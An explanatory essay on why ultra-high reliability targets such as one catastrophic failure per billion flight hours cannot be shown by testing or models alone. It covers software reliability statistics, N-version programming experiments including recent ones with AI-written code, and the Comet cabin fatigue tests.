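# Certifying ultra-high reliability in new hazardous technologies: the limits of tests and models, and the role of experience

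## What it means to certify that a technology will almost never fail

Governments allow some hazardous technologies into use only after an official body has judged them safe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges airliners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges reactors. Both have to decide before a new design has carried a passenger or supplied any power, when nobody yet knows how often it fails. They cannot wait to find out, because that would mean waiting for crashes and meltdowns. According to the sociologist John Downer, in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), assessing one new design occupies hundreds of highly qualified people for several years and costs millions of dollars.

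Certification is the formal judgement, made before use, that a design meets a required level of safety. For airliners and reactors, the requirement mostly concerns reliability, meaning how rarely the system fails, rather than how many people would survive a failure. Engineers cannot measure reliability with an instrument, as they can weight or volume, because reliability is the absence of failure. It also depends on the conditions in which people use the system and on what they agree to count as a failure.

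These difficulties grow when a technology needs ultra-high reliability, which means a failure rate so low that no test of practical length could demonstrate it. The usual example is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a single unit would take more than 114,000 years to run that long.

### Where the billion hours come from

American law requires that a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause one. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The law states this requirement without numbers, but the FAA's official guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), provides them and ties the acceptable frequency of a failure condition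 to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

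The bottom figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working out how to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft, they reasoned, should do no worse, so all its systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. But nobody could tell whether a design met that target until they had analysed every system on the aircraft numerically and added up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

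10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure condition

The matching European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the hundred as "arbitrarily" assumed rather than counted. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers since. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it revised the underlying rule, largely because aircraft systems had become far more integrated since it set the earlier criteria in 1970.

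The standard applies to each failure condition separately, so it does not promise the same reliability for the whole aircraft. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times over the life of that fleet, which fits the official definition of "extremely improbable" as a failure that nobody anticipates will happen to any aircraft of the type. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the expected number of failures would be nine. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen.

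The agency cites experience as its reason for keeping the Concorde numbers. It reports that airliners designed under this guidance, which combines numbers, judgement and protection against single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service. That reason does not automatically apply to other machines. The International Federation of Airworthiness has described a European plan to use the same billion-hour figure for electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities, but these aircraft have little service record of their own.

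### Tests, models and service experience

A test is a trial of a system, or part of it, under conditions the tester chooses. Its great advantage is that testers observe the outcome, for example whether a pump runs or seizes, instead of assuming it. If a system is simple and has only a few functions, testers can sometimes try them all, and the FAA accepts such exhaustive testing as a way to find design errors. For complex or closely connected systems, the agency considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because engineers cannot determine all the states the system might be in, or impractical, because there are too many to try. Testing is also limited by time. Running many copies at once shortens a reliability test, but not nearly enough to accumulate a billion hours of operation.

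Engineers get around the limit on testing time by using a model, which calculates or simulates the behaviour of the whole system from assumptions and data on its parts. The central idea is redundancy, which means fitting more units than the job needs so that one can fail without harm. Suppose a test shows that a unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If two such units work in parallel and fail independently, the chance that both fail in that period is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. Downer argues that every formal assessment of an ultra-reliable system is essentially this procedure of testing the parts and multiplying the results.

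That calculation is valid only if the units fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of several backup parts for the same reason, and the FAA lists many possible reasons, including leaking fluid, a local fire, the loss of a shared power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and a mistake in maintenance. Even a small share of such failures makes the calculated risk far too low. Suppose one unit failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other unit. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is a hundred times higher than the calculated figure. To confirm by testing that the true share is smaller, engineers would have to watch pairs of units for a time comparable to the very long tests that the model was meant to replace.

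If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the whole set as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. The FAA mostly leaves human error out of the calculations because it does not consider numerical estimates of mistakes by crews or mechanics feasible. Instead, specialists judge whether people can reasonably do what the design requires of them.

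Service experience is the record of how a system, or a close relative of it, has performed in real use. To rate the reliability of an infantry rifle, for example, an army looks up how often rifles of that type have failed and assumes that the conditions of manufacture and use will stay the same. It doesn't have to simulate those conditions, because the record comes from real use. But the assumption can fail. Downer notes that when American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, humidity and changing standards of discipline undermined much of the existing reliability data for their rifles. An army can tolerate many jammed rifles while it gathers a new record, but nobody would accept repeated failures of an airliner for the same purpose.

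Under the FAA's guidance, a good service record for similar systems can support a claim about a system in a new airliner, and for simple, conventional equipment it may be enough even where a failure would be catastrophic. The applicant has to identify the differences and explain why the old record still applies. For complex systems, the similarity has to extend to every relevant attribute, including how the equipment is installed in the aircraft.

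Downer portrays regulators as treating reliability like a measurable property that tests and models can establish in advance. That seems a fair description of the formal paperwork, but the FAA is more cautious in its own guidance. It presents numerical analysis as a supplement to engineering judgement and says that a calculation alone is generally too uncertain to show that something is extremely improbable. It also exempts emergency lighting and certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement, because so many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out the odds. For this equipment, the FAA instead asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

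### The problem of relevance

Tests and models share a weakness that better equipment does not remove. Testers cannot list every factor that might matter, or check that their list is complete, which philosophers sometimes call the problem of relevance. Downer (2019) develops this argument in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*.

A test must differ from real-world conditions to be useful. A laboratory comparing the strength of two metals excludes moisture, impurities and temperature changes because they would muddle the comparison. Safety testers instead try to reproduce everything about real use except the danger, so test crews fly a new aircraft without passengers. A safety test that matched real use in every respect would put the same people at risk. Testers therefore have to decide which differences don't matter.

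Testers need to know what could affect the result, and the list of possible factors has no known end. It includes temperature, vibration, the age of a part, small manufacturing flaws, the way a mechanic tightened a bolt, and any combination of these. Testers can control only a finite number of factors. In practice, regulators limit the list by convention. The FAA, for example, asks applicants to consider outside conditions such as turbulence and lightning only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. It is hard to see how an assessment could finish otherwise, but a list based on standards and precedent includes only factors that somebody has already thought of.

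Checking whether a test is realistic requires further assumptions. If a rig shakes a component to imitate flight, for example, engineers might compare its vibrations with readings from sensors on an aircraft. They are then assuming that they put the sensors in the right places, that the flights were typical, and that vibration is what wears the component out. They can check these assumptions too, but only by making new ones. Such checks are worth doing and often find mistakes, but engineers still have to take it partly on trust that the test is suitable.

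Downer draws here on sociologists who had studied how scientists and engineers settle such doubts in practice, among them Trevor Pinch, Harry Collins and Donald MacKenzie. Collins called a version of the circle the "experimenter's regress": researchers judge an experiment by whether it gives the right result, but they need the experiment to learn what the right result is. MacKenzie's work on American ballistic missiles offers a practical example. As Downer recounts it, engineers who took part in the missile tests privately doubted that the results could be extrapolated to operational performance, because they knew what hidden assumptions the tests contained. Nobody could run a fully realistic test, because that would have been a nuclear war. The engineers' doubts suggest that the problem troubles people who build things as well as philosophers, though they don't prove that the missiles would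 have missed.

Downer extends the argument to accidents. The belief that misleads a designer may also shape the test, and then the design will pass. He calls the resulting failures epistemic accidents, meaning accidents caused by a belief that was well founded at the time but proved false.

### Why small doubts matter at one in a billion

Engineers have a good answer to much of this. Walter Vincenti, an engineer who wrote about engineering knowledge, argued that engineers seek what is useful more than what is true, and that philosophers' puzzles rarely defeat them. The historian of technology Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Engineers also routinely build in a margin to guard against factors they have not thought of. For example, a beam that can carry twice its expected load will hold despite many mistakes about the load.

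Downer grants the point for most of engineering, but he argues that a claim of ultra-high reliability is different because it amounts to a claim of near certainty, which even small doubts about the evidence undermine.

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the tests of a machine missed some condition, and that if they did, the machine will fail about once in 10,000 hours for that reason. This doubt adds 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, to the chance of failure in any given hour. If the machine is a pump that its makers expect to fail once in 1,000 hours anyway, the addition is negligible, and Constant is right to disregard it. If the claimed rate is one failure in a billion hours, the addition is a hundred times the claimed rate, even though the evidence is equally good in both cases. Errors in the other direction can't balance this one. The tests may well have made the machine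 look worse than it is, but correcting for that can lower a rate of one in a billion by at most one in a billion.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes the same difficulty as a "march of nines". In his example, a system that works 99.99 percent of the time fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, so its designers have to understand whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. If they add another nine, they have to understand what might happen in 100,000 hours, including odd combinations of weather, material and software that would probably never have occurred in the shorter period. Each added nine makes the relevant events ten times rarer, and makes it more likely that nobody has thought to test for one of them.

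The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it concerns the evidence for a machine's reliability. The machine may be as reliable as its makers claim even if their tests and models fall well short of proving it. Airliners are the engineers' best example, since their safety record has mostly matched the regulators' figures. Downer accepts that record and attributes it to decades of learning from aircraft in service.

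## Flight-control software: a failure rate too low to test

In many modern airliners, a computer controls the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. It reads the pilot's commands and the aircraft's sensors ten or more times a second and calculates how far each surface should move. A bad enough mistake could crash the aircraft, so the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to the system the computer runs.

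A program can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and the same input in the same circumstances normally produces the same answer, but nobody can predict when a flight will next produce a combination of inputs that the program handles wrongly. For this reason, Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that engineers need probabilities for design faults just as they do for broken parts.

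### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Testers who have seen no failures can ask how high λ could be before such a clean run would be surprising. If they count anything with less than a 5 percent chance as surprising, the limit is:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

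After a test of T hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 3/T. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would end without a failure less than one time in twenty. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/T. The table applies the 95 percent rule to the FAA's four classes of failure.

| Failure rate to be supported, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
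|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Running more units at once divides the calendar time by the number of units, provided that the units are identical, the failure rate stays constant, and the testers notice every failure. With software, each copy also needs its own stream of inputs, in the proportions that real flights would produce. A thousand copies of a program that receive the same inputs will give the same answers, so testing them provides no more evidence than testing one.

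The calculation also assumes that no failures occur during testing. After a single failure, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, provided the testers leave the fault in place. In practice they would fix it, which would give them a different program.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running, the average wait for one failure would be 114 years. The two NASA researchers thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant computers were expensive. They also considered running the tests faster than real time. That works well for a system that receives one input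 a day, because testers could finish in about sixteen months. It looked hopeless for flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second and the software already uses most of the computer's capacity.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but they asked what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that before the test, engineers know so little that they treat every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is then

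t / (t + s)

A program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has a nine-in-ten chance of lasting another 111. Engineers who want good odds of a billion hours without failure therefore need either billions of hours of evidence or other strong grounds for confidence. Bayesian methods can include such grounds in the calculation, but someone still has to justify them.

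### Predicting reliability from the bugs already found

Most programs fail during testing, and programmers fix the bugs and continue. Testers can use this history in a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rate as bugs are fixed and extends it to the latest version. The aim is to reduce how long they need to run that version.

Butler and Finelli tried a growth model on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs, and the fitted curve implied that each removal cut the rate by about three quarters. At ten inputs a second, the target for a ten-hour flight meant fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after programmers removed 23 bugs. But they can remove a bug only after it causes a failure, and the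 last bugs would do so extremely rarely. Across the six programs, the expected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on the trend holding far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

Littlewood found diminishing returns from testing in every set of failure data that his research centre had analysed. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after about 6,400 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after about 74,000. Testing for nearly twelve times as long had improved reliability less than fourfold. Returns diminish because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Testing finds the frequent ones early, and removing them helps a great deal, but each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults in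 each product were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about every five years.

Littlewood thought a more serious problem for safety-critical systems was that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the old one it may be. Growth models mostly assume that repairs succeed, or they average out the bad ones. The cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only failure-free hours since the last change, which brings testers back to the 3/T limit.

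### Multiplying the failure rates of backup channels

Engineers usually try to get past this limit by multiplying the failure rates of backup parts, which works only if the parts fail independently. If p is the chance that one of two backup channels fails and β is the share of failures that affect both, the chance of losing both is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The second term covers independent failures and shrinks with the square of p. The shared term shrinks only in proportion to p, so it soon dominates. With p at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

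| Share of failures that affect both channels | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

A third channel does not help much. It would lower the calculated chance to one in a trillion if all three failed independently, but if 1 percent of failures affect all three, the chance stays at about one in a million. With two channels, the independent term is larger than the shared term only if β is smaller than p. So the more reliable the channels are, the smaller the shared fraction must be for multiplying their failure chances to give even roughly the right answer.

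For physical faults, engineers can do a lot to reduce this fraction, for example by giving each channel its own housing and power supply, but they can still miss a shared cause. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any indication of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after descending out of the ash and landed safely.

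Identical copies of a program share all their faults. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the guidance computer shut down after 39 seconds because it had produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

The equipment that chooses between channels can also make errors. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly after leaving Perth in Australia because an accelerometer had failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed one would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer handled incorrectly. As Downer points out, manufacturers can't solve the problem by duplicating the selecting equipment, because something would then have to choose between the duplicates.

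Engineers can try to avoid shared software faults by writing several different programs for the same job and letting them vote. Butler and Finelli calculated the failure rate of a system of three programs, which fails when at least two are wrong at the same time. If each program has a one-in-a-million chance of error per run, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the same test results are compatible with anything from no failures to about one failure in 100 hours.

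Testing can't settle whether such programs fail independently, because coincident failures would be too rare to observe. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, any two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no coincident failures, and testers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000. Experiments can therefore reveal strong dependence between programs that fail fairly often, but they can't establish independence at the level airliners need.

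### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Computer scientists call the voting scheme N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run together, and the system usually acts on the majority answer. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), conjectured that teams working separately would seldom make errors that coincide. Some engineers assumed in their calculations that the teams' errors were statistically independent. By the late 1980s, Airbus was using the technique in its A320.

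Knight and Leveson (1985) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven graduate and final-year students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all used the same specification and worked in isolation. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs, drawn in proportions that people at Boeing considered realistic, and counted a failure whenever any of 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

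The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Voting still helped, since groups of three failed on only about 0.00004 of the inputs. Under the multiplication rule, which assumes independence, the average failure rate would imply at most about 0.0000015, so the groups failed roughly 25 times as often as expected.

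Avizienis and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They complained mainly that the students who wrote the programs had followed a "casual programming process", and that proper N-version programming, with strict rules for communication and testing, would have removed most of the faults. They also considered 200 acceptance tests too few and the problem too small to allow much variety. They contrasted the results with their own study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults had been rare.

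Knight and Leveson answered these points nearly five years after the experiment, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests had only screened programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. Their six-page specification left room for variety because it described what the program should do but not how, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. Many of their programs had done so, sometimes because of mistakes in unrelated parts of the code.

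Their best evidence was a separate study led by NASA, which also rejected the hypothesis that different programs fail independently. The study used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part.

The reply is convincing on independence, which is what the experiment tested. A stricter process would probably have left fewer faults, but the critics had no data showing that the remaining ones would cause failures independently. The criticism about students is stronger, because all these experiments used student programmers on small problems. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results, though they saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures. They claimed only that the assumption of independence had failed for their problem, and that nobody should rely on N-version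 programming for ultra-high reliability until someone had shown that it could provide it.

AI coding tools have since made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification, using 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the programs that failed had the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

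Ron and colleagues call their results strong evidence for N-version programming. Across every possible group of three, majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It also got rid of the worst case, a program that failed on 10,469 inputs. That program had passed all 200 acceptance tests, but by the 3/T rule, 200 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent. Voting did little about the shared mistake. The published totals imply that nearly every group that failed did so on about 419 inputs, roughly as many as a typical faulty program alone.

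*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers a wider range, with 224 problems and five languages, and again finds that failures are strongly correlated. Knight and Leveson had suggested that people with similar training make similar mistakes. Thomas, in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), suspects that AI models may similarly share weaknesses, and wants more research before anyone relies on the technique for safety.

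### When software reliability can be measured

Software reliability can still be measured at more modest levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure it wherever they can, because leaving the number out can lead them to work on the wrong risks. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and the device fails once in 100 times. A third part has no backup and fails once in 100,000. Analysts often assume an implausibly low failure rate for the program, which makes the third part look like the main risk. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the pair fails once in 10,000, even if their failures are independent, and deserves attention first.

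Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, shows that modest reliability claims can be tested quickly. About 4.6 million tests without a failure justify claiming a failure rate of one in a million per use, with 99 percent confidence. His test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a single core could finish in about four hours. Some programs are small enough to test completely. A program that takes three numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core machine could test at that speed in under four hours. If a program that shuts down dangerous equipment is too large to test completely, testers may still be able to try every input that should trigger a shutdown.

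Ashmore's claims do not contradict Butler and Finelli's. His one-in-a-million figure applies to each use of a program that acts on demand, and he accepts that reliability is much harder to show for software that runs continuously. Supporting a rate of one failure in a million hours for such software would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible.

Ashmore's figures suggest that faster computers have weakened part of the older argument. At ten inputs a second, three billion hours of flight come to about 10¹⁴ inputs. Without the step that checks the answers, his system ran about a million cases a second on each core, so a thousand cores would get through 10¹⁴ inputs in a little over a day. Checking every answer, at his slower speed, would take 10,000 cores about a year. Real flight software would take longer because it is larger and depends on timing and on what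 happened earlier in the flight, but even so, the number of hours may no longer be the main obstacle.

But those hours would take place in a simulator, so the 3/T limit would apply only to the kinds of flight that the simulator can generate. If its designers had never thought of a sensor failing at high voltage, the program could pass every test and still go wrong when that happened in flight. Ashmore himself says that his method requires test inputs that match real use, test hardware that behaves like the real hardware, and an automatic checker that has the right answers. The method also cannot detect a mistake in the requirements.

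### What a formal proof can add

Engineers can avoid sampling inputs by proving that a program is correct. They write its requirements in mathematical language and then prove, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the program meets them for every possible input. They therefore don't need to estimate how often each input will occur.

However, a proof shows only that a program meets its stated requirements. In the missile experiment, trying to prove the AI-written programs correct would have exposed the mistake about circles, because the specification clearly required something else. But the specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles, and some programs failed because they measured them differently from the reference program. A proof would have confirmed whichever reading the engineers had written into the mathematics. Any proof also assumes that the processor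 works as described and that the sensors behave as specified.

Proof and testing can support each other. Suppose engineers think there is one chance in a thousand that their proof rests on a false assumption, and that if it does, the program fails once in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. That is a thousand times lower than testing alone would support, but still ten times too high for a catastrophic failure. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the engineers would have to show that the chance of a false assumption is only one in 10,000, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can compare formal proof with N-version programming only at low or moderate reliability. For ultra-reliable systems, engineers have to choose between them on other grounds.

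### When software counts as "proven in use"

In practice, certifiers often rely on how a program was developed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) examines the main international standard for industrial safety systems, which sets a required failure rate for each safety function. The standard recommends methods for developing the software but does not make developers demonstrate that the software achieves its share of that rate. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated the software's reliability.

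Some developers offer a service record as evidence and describe their software as "proven in use". In a typical case, a company has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a new safety system that may fail at most once in ten million hours. By the arithmetic, 46 million hours would be enough for 99 percent confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood say that the claim would usually fail anyway, because the formula works only under these conditions:

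- The new use has to present the same inputs in the same proportions as the old one.
- Somebody has to have noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another fault had hidden.
- The chance of failure has to stay constant over time.
- Each run has to start from a known state, with nothing left over from the run before.
- No unrecorded feature of the surroundings can have affected the results.

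A reactor protection program can come close to meeting these conditions because it often resets itself after each use and handles only a short series of measurements. An operating system cannot come close, because it may run for months between restarts, and everything it receives in that time counts as one long input that will almost certainly never recur.

Two examples show how such a claim can go wrong. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier may leave maintenance sessions out of the service record because they seem irrelevant. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there despite its clean record. In the other example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors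 switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new inputs must be identical in distribution, not just similar. A small difference does have a limited effect. If one input in a million differs from the old pattern, the chance of failure per input can rise by at most one in a million. But if the required rate is one in a billion, that increase could be a thousand times the allowed rate. Ariane 5's guidance software had a good service record on Ariane 4, but it failed when the new rocket's flight path produced a number too big for it.

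## The Comet and Aloha Flight 243: fatigue tests that missed how cabins fail

Unlike a program, an airliner's cabin wears out. On every flight, the pressurised air inside stretches the metal skin slightly, and the skin relaxes after landing. Enough repetitions can cause fatigue, the cracking of metal that would easily carry a larger constant load. Engineers can test for fatigue by repeatedly pumping air or water in and out of a cabin. At about a minute a cycle, simulating 10,000 flights takes roughly a week, so testers can easily cover a cabin's whole life. Even so, two cabin designs failed in service after passing tests that simulated more flights than they were meant to make.

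### De Havilland's tests of the Comet

The Comet, built by the British manufacturer de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers and entered service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its cabin had to hold a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50 percent more than usual. After two Comets broke up in 1954, a court of inquiry under a judge, Lord Cohen, examined how de Havilland had tested the design. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation published the findings in *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

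British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times its working pressure, and to be strong enough for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to double the working pressure. The company believed a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on certification, agreed. In early tests on a 26-foot nose section, engineers applied pressures between the working pressure and double that level about 30 times, and pressures slightly above the working pressure about 2,000 times.

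By the middle of 1952, engineers had begun to doubt that strength alone protected a cabin from fatigue. A year later the Board proposed a test of 15,000 loadings. In July 1953 de Havilland began applying the working pressure to the same nose section again, and did so about another 16,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. Later accounts give either 16,000 or 18,000 loadings. Both figures come from the inquiry, and the larger one includes the 2,000 earlier loadings. The company wanted a Comet to last for about 10,000 flights, and none had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

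### Two losses and a water tank

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, soon after leaving Rome, and all 35 people aboard died. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely. It considered fatigue in the wing, but de Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 test loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, after many modifications, none meant to guard against fatigue in the cabin. On 8 April another Comet, which had made 900 flights, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. People had relied on the test first for reassurance about aircraft already in service, and then as a reason to look elsewhere for the cause of the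 first loss.

Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank. They filled both with water, pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight, and bent the wings as gusts would. With air, a burst would have been like a 500-pound bomb exploding and would probably have destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and after another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, the cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window. The tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing, so the head of the structures department, P. B. Walker, suggested that the test aircraft's total of 3,060 flights might equal about 2,500 in service.

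| Cabin | Highest pressure it had undergone | Flights or loadings before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's nose section | 2 times working pressure | About 18,000 |
| Aircraft tested at Farnborough | 1⅓ times | 3,060 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1⅓ times | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 1⅓ times | 900 |

Some of this spread is normal. At high stress, the fatigue lives of structures built to the same drawings vary by at least nine to one, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. The lives of the three complete aircraft differ by less than four to one. But de Havilland's nose section lasted twenty times as long as the aircraft lost near Naples, which suggests that normal variation was not the only reason it lasted longer.

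### How an overload made the test section last longer

De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 psi in the skin near the window corners, less than half the roughly 65,000 psi that would break the alloy. The Farnborough engineers fixed strain gauges to the skin and estimated that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000 psi. De Havilland doubted this figure because, if it was right, its own test at twice the working pressure would have produced 86,000 psi at that point and torn the skin. The court's technical assessors explained that the metal there had stretched permanently instead.

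A simplified calculation shows what that does. Suppose the alloy starts to stretch permanently at 50,000 psi and carries no more stress as it stretches. At twice the working pressure, the stress at the corner rises to 50,000 psi and stays there while the metal gives way a little. When the testers release the pressure, the metal springs back elastically, and the stress falls by the full 86,000 psi:

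50,000 − 86,000 = −36,000 psi

The minus sign means compression. The surrounding skin has returned to its original size and is squeezing a small patch that is now slightly too big for its place. The next time the cabin reaches working pressure, the stress at the corner rises by 43,000 psi:

−36,000 + 43,000 = 7,000 psi

Without the overload, the stress at the corner would go from zero to 43,000 psi on every flight. In the overloaded cabin the range is just as large, but most of it is compression, which tends to hold cracks closed, so cracks start later and grow more slowly. The Comets in the table that flew had been pressurized to only one and a third times their working pressure. By the same arithmetic, that would have left about 7,000 psi of compression and a peak of about 36,000 psi on each flight, so the overload would have protected them much less.

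The FAA's online account of the accidents, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, calls this effect cold-working and attributes the 16,000 cycles largely to it. The court was more cautious, calling the effect "at any rate a partial explanation" and saying that there could be no direct proof. The nose section also lacked some of a real cabin's windows, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end close to the windows that mattered. The assessors could not say whether the bulkhead had made the section stronger or weaker. The court's caution seems justified, because a test of one specimen could not separate these influences.

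### The story about square windows

The evidence only partly supports the popular account, repeated in Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), that the Comets crashed because their passenger windows were square. The passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners of three-inch radius. The court concluded that the Elba aircraft first broke near a roof window that covered a radio aerial, probably at a bolt hole. In the tank at Farnborough, the failure began at an escape hatch. Nobody ever found where the Naples aircraft started to fail (Aerossurance, *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, 2017).

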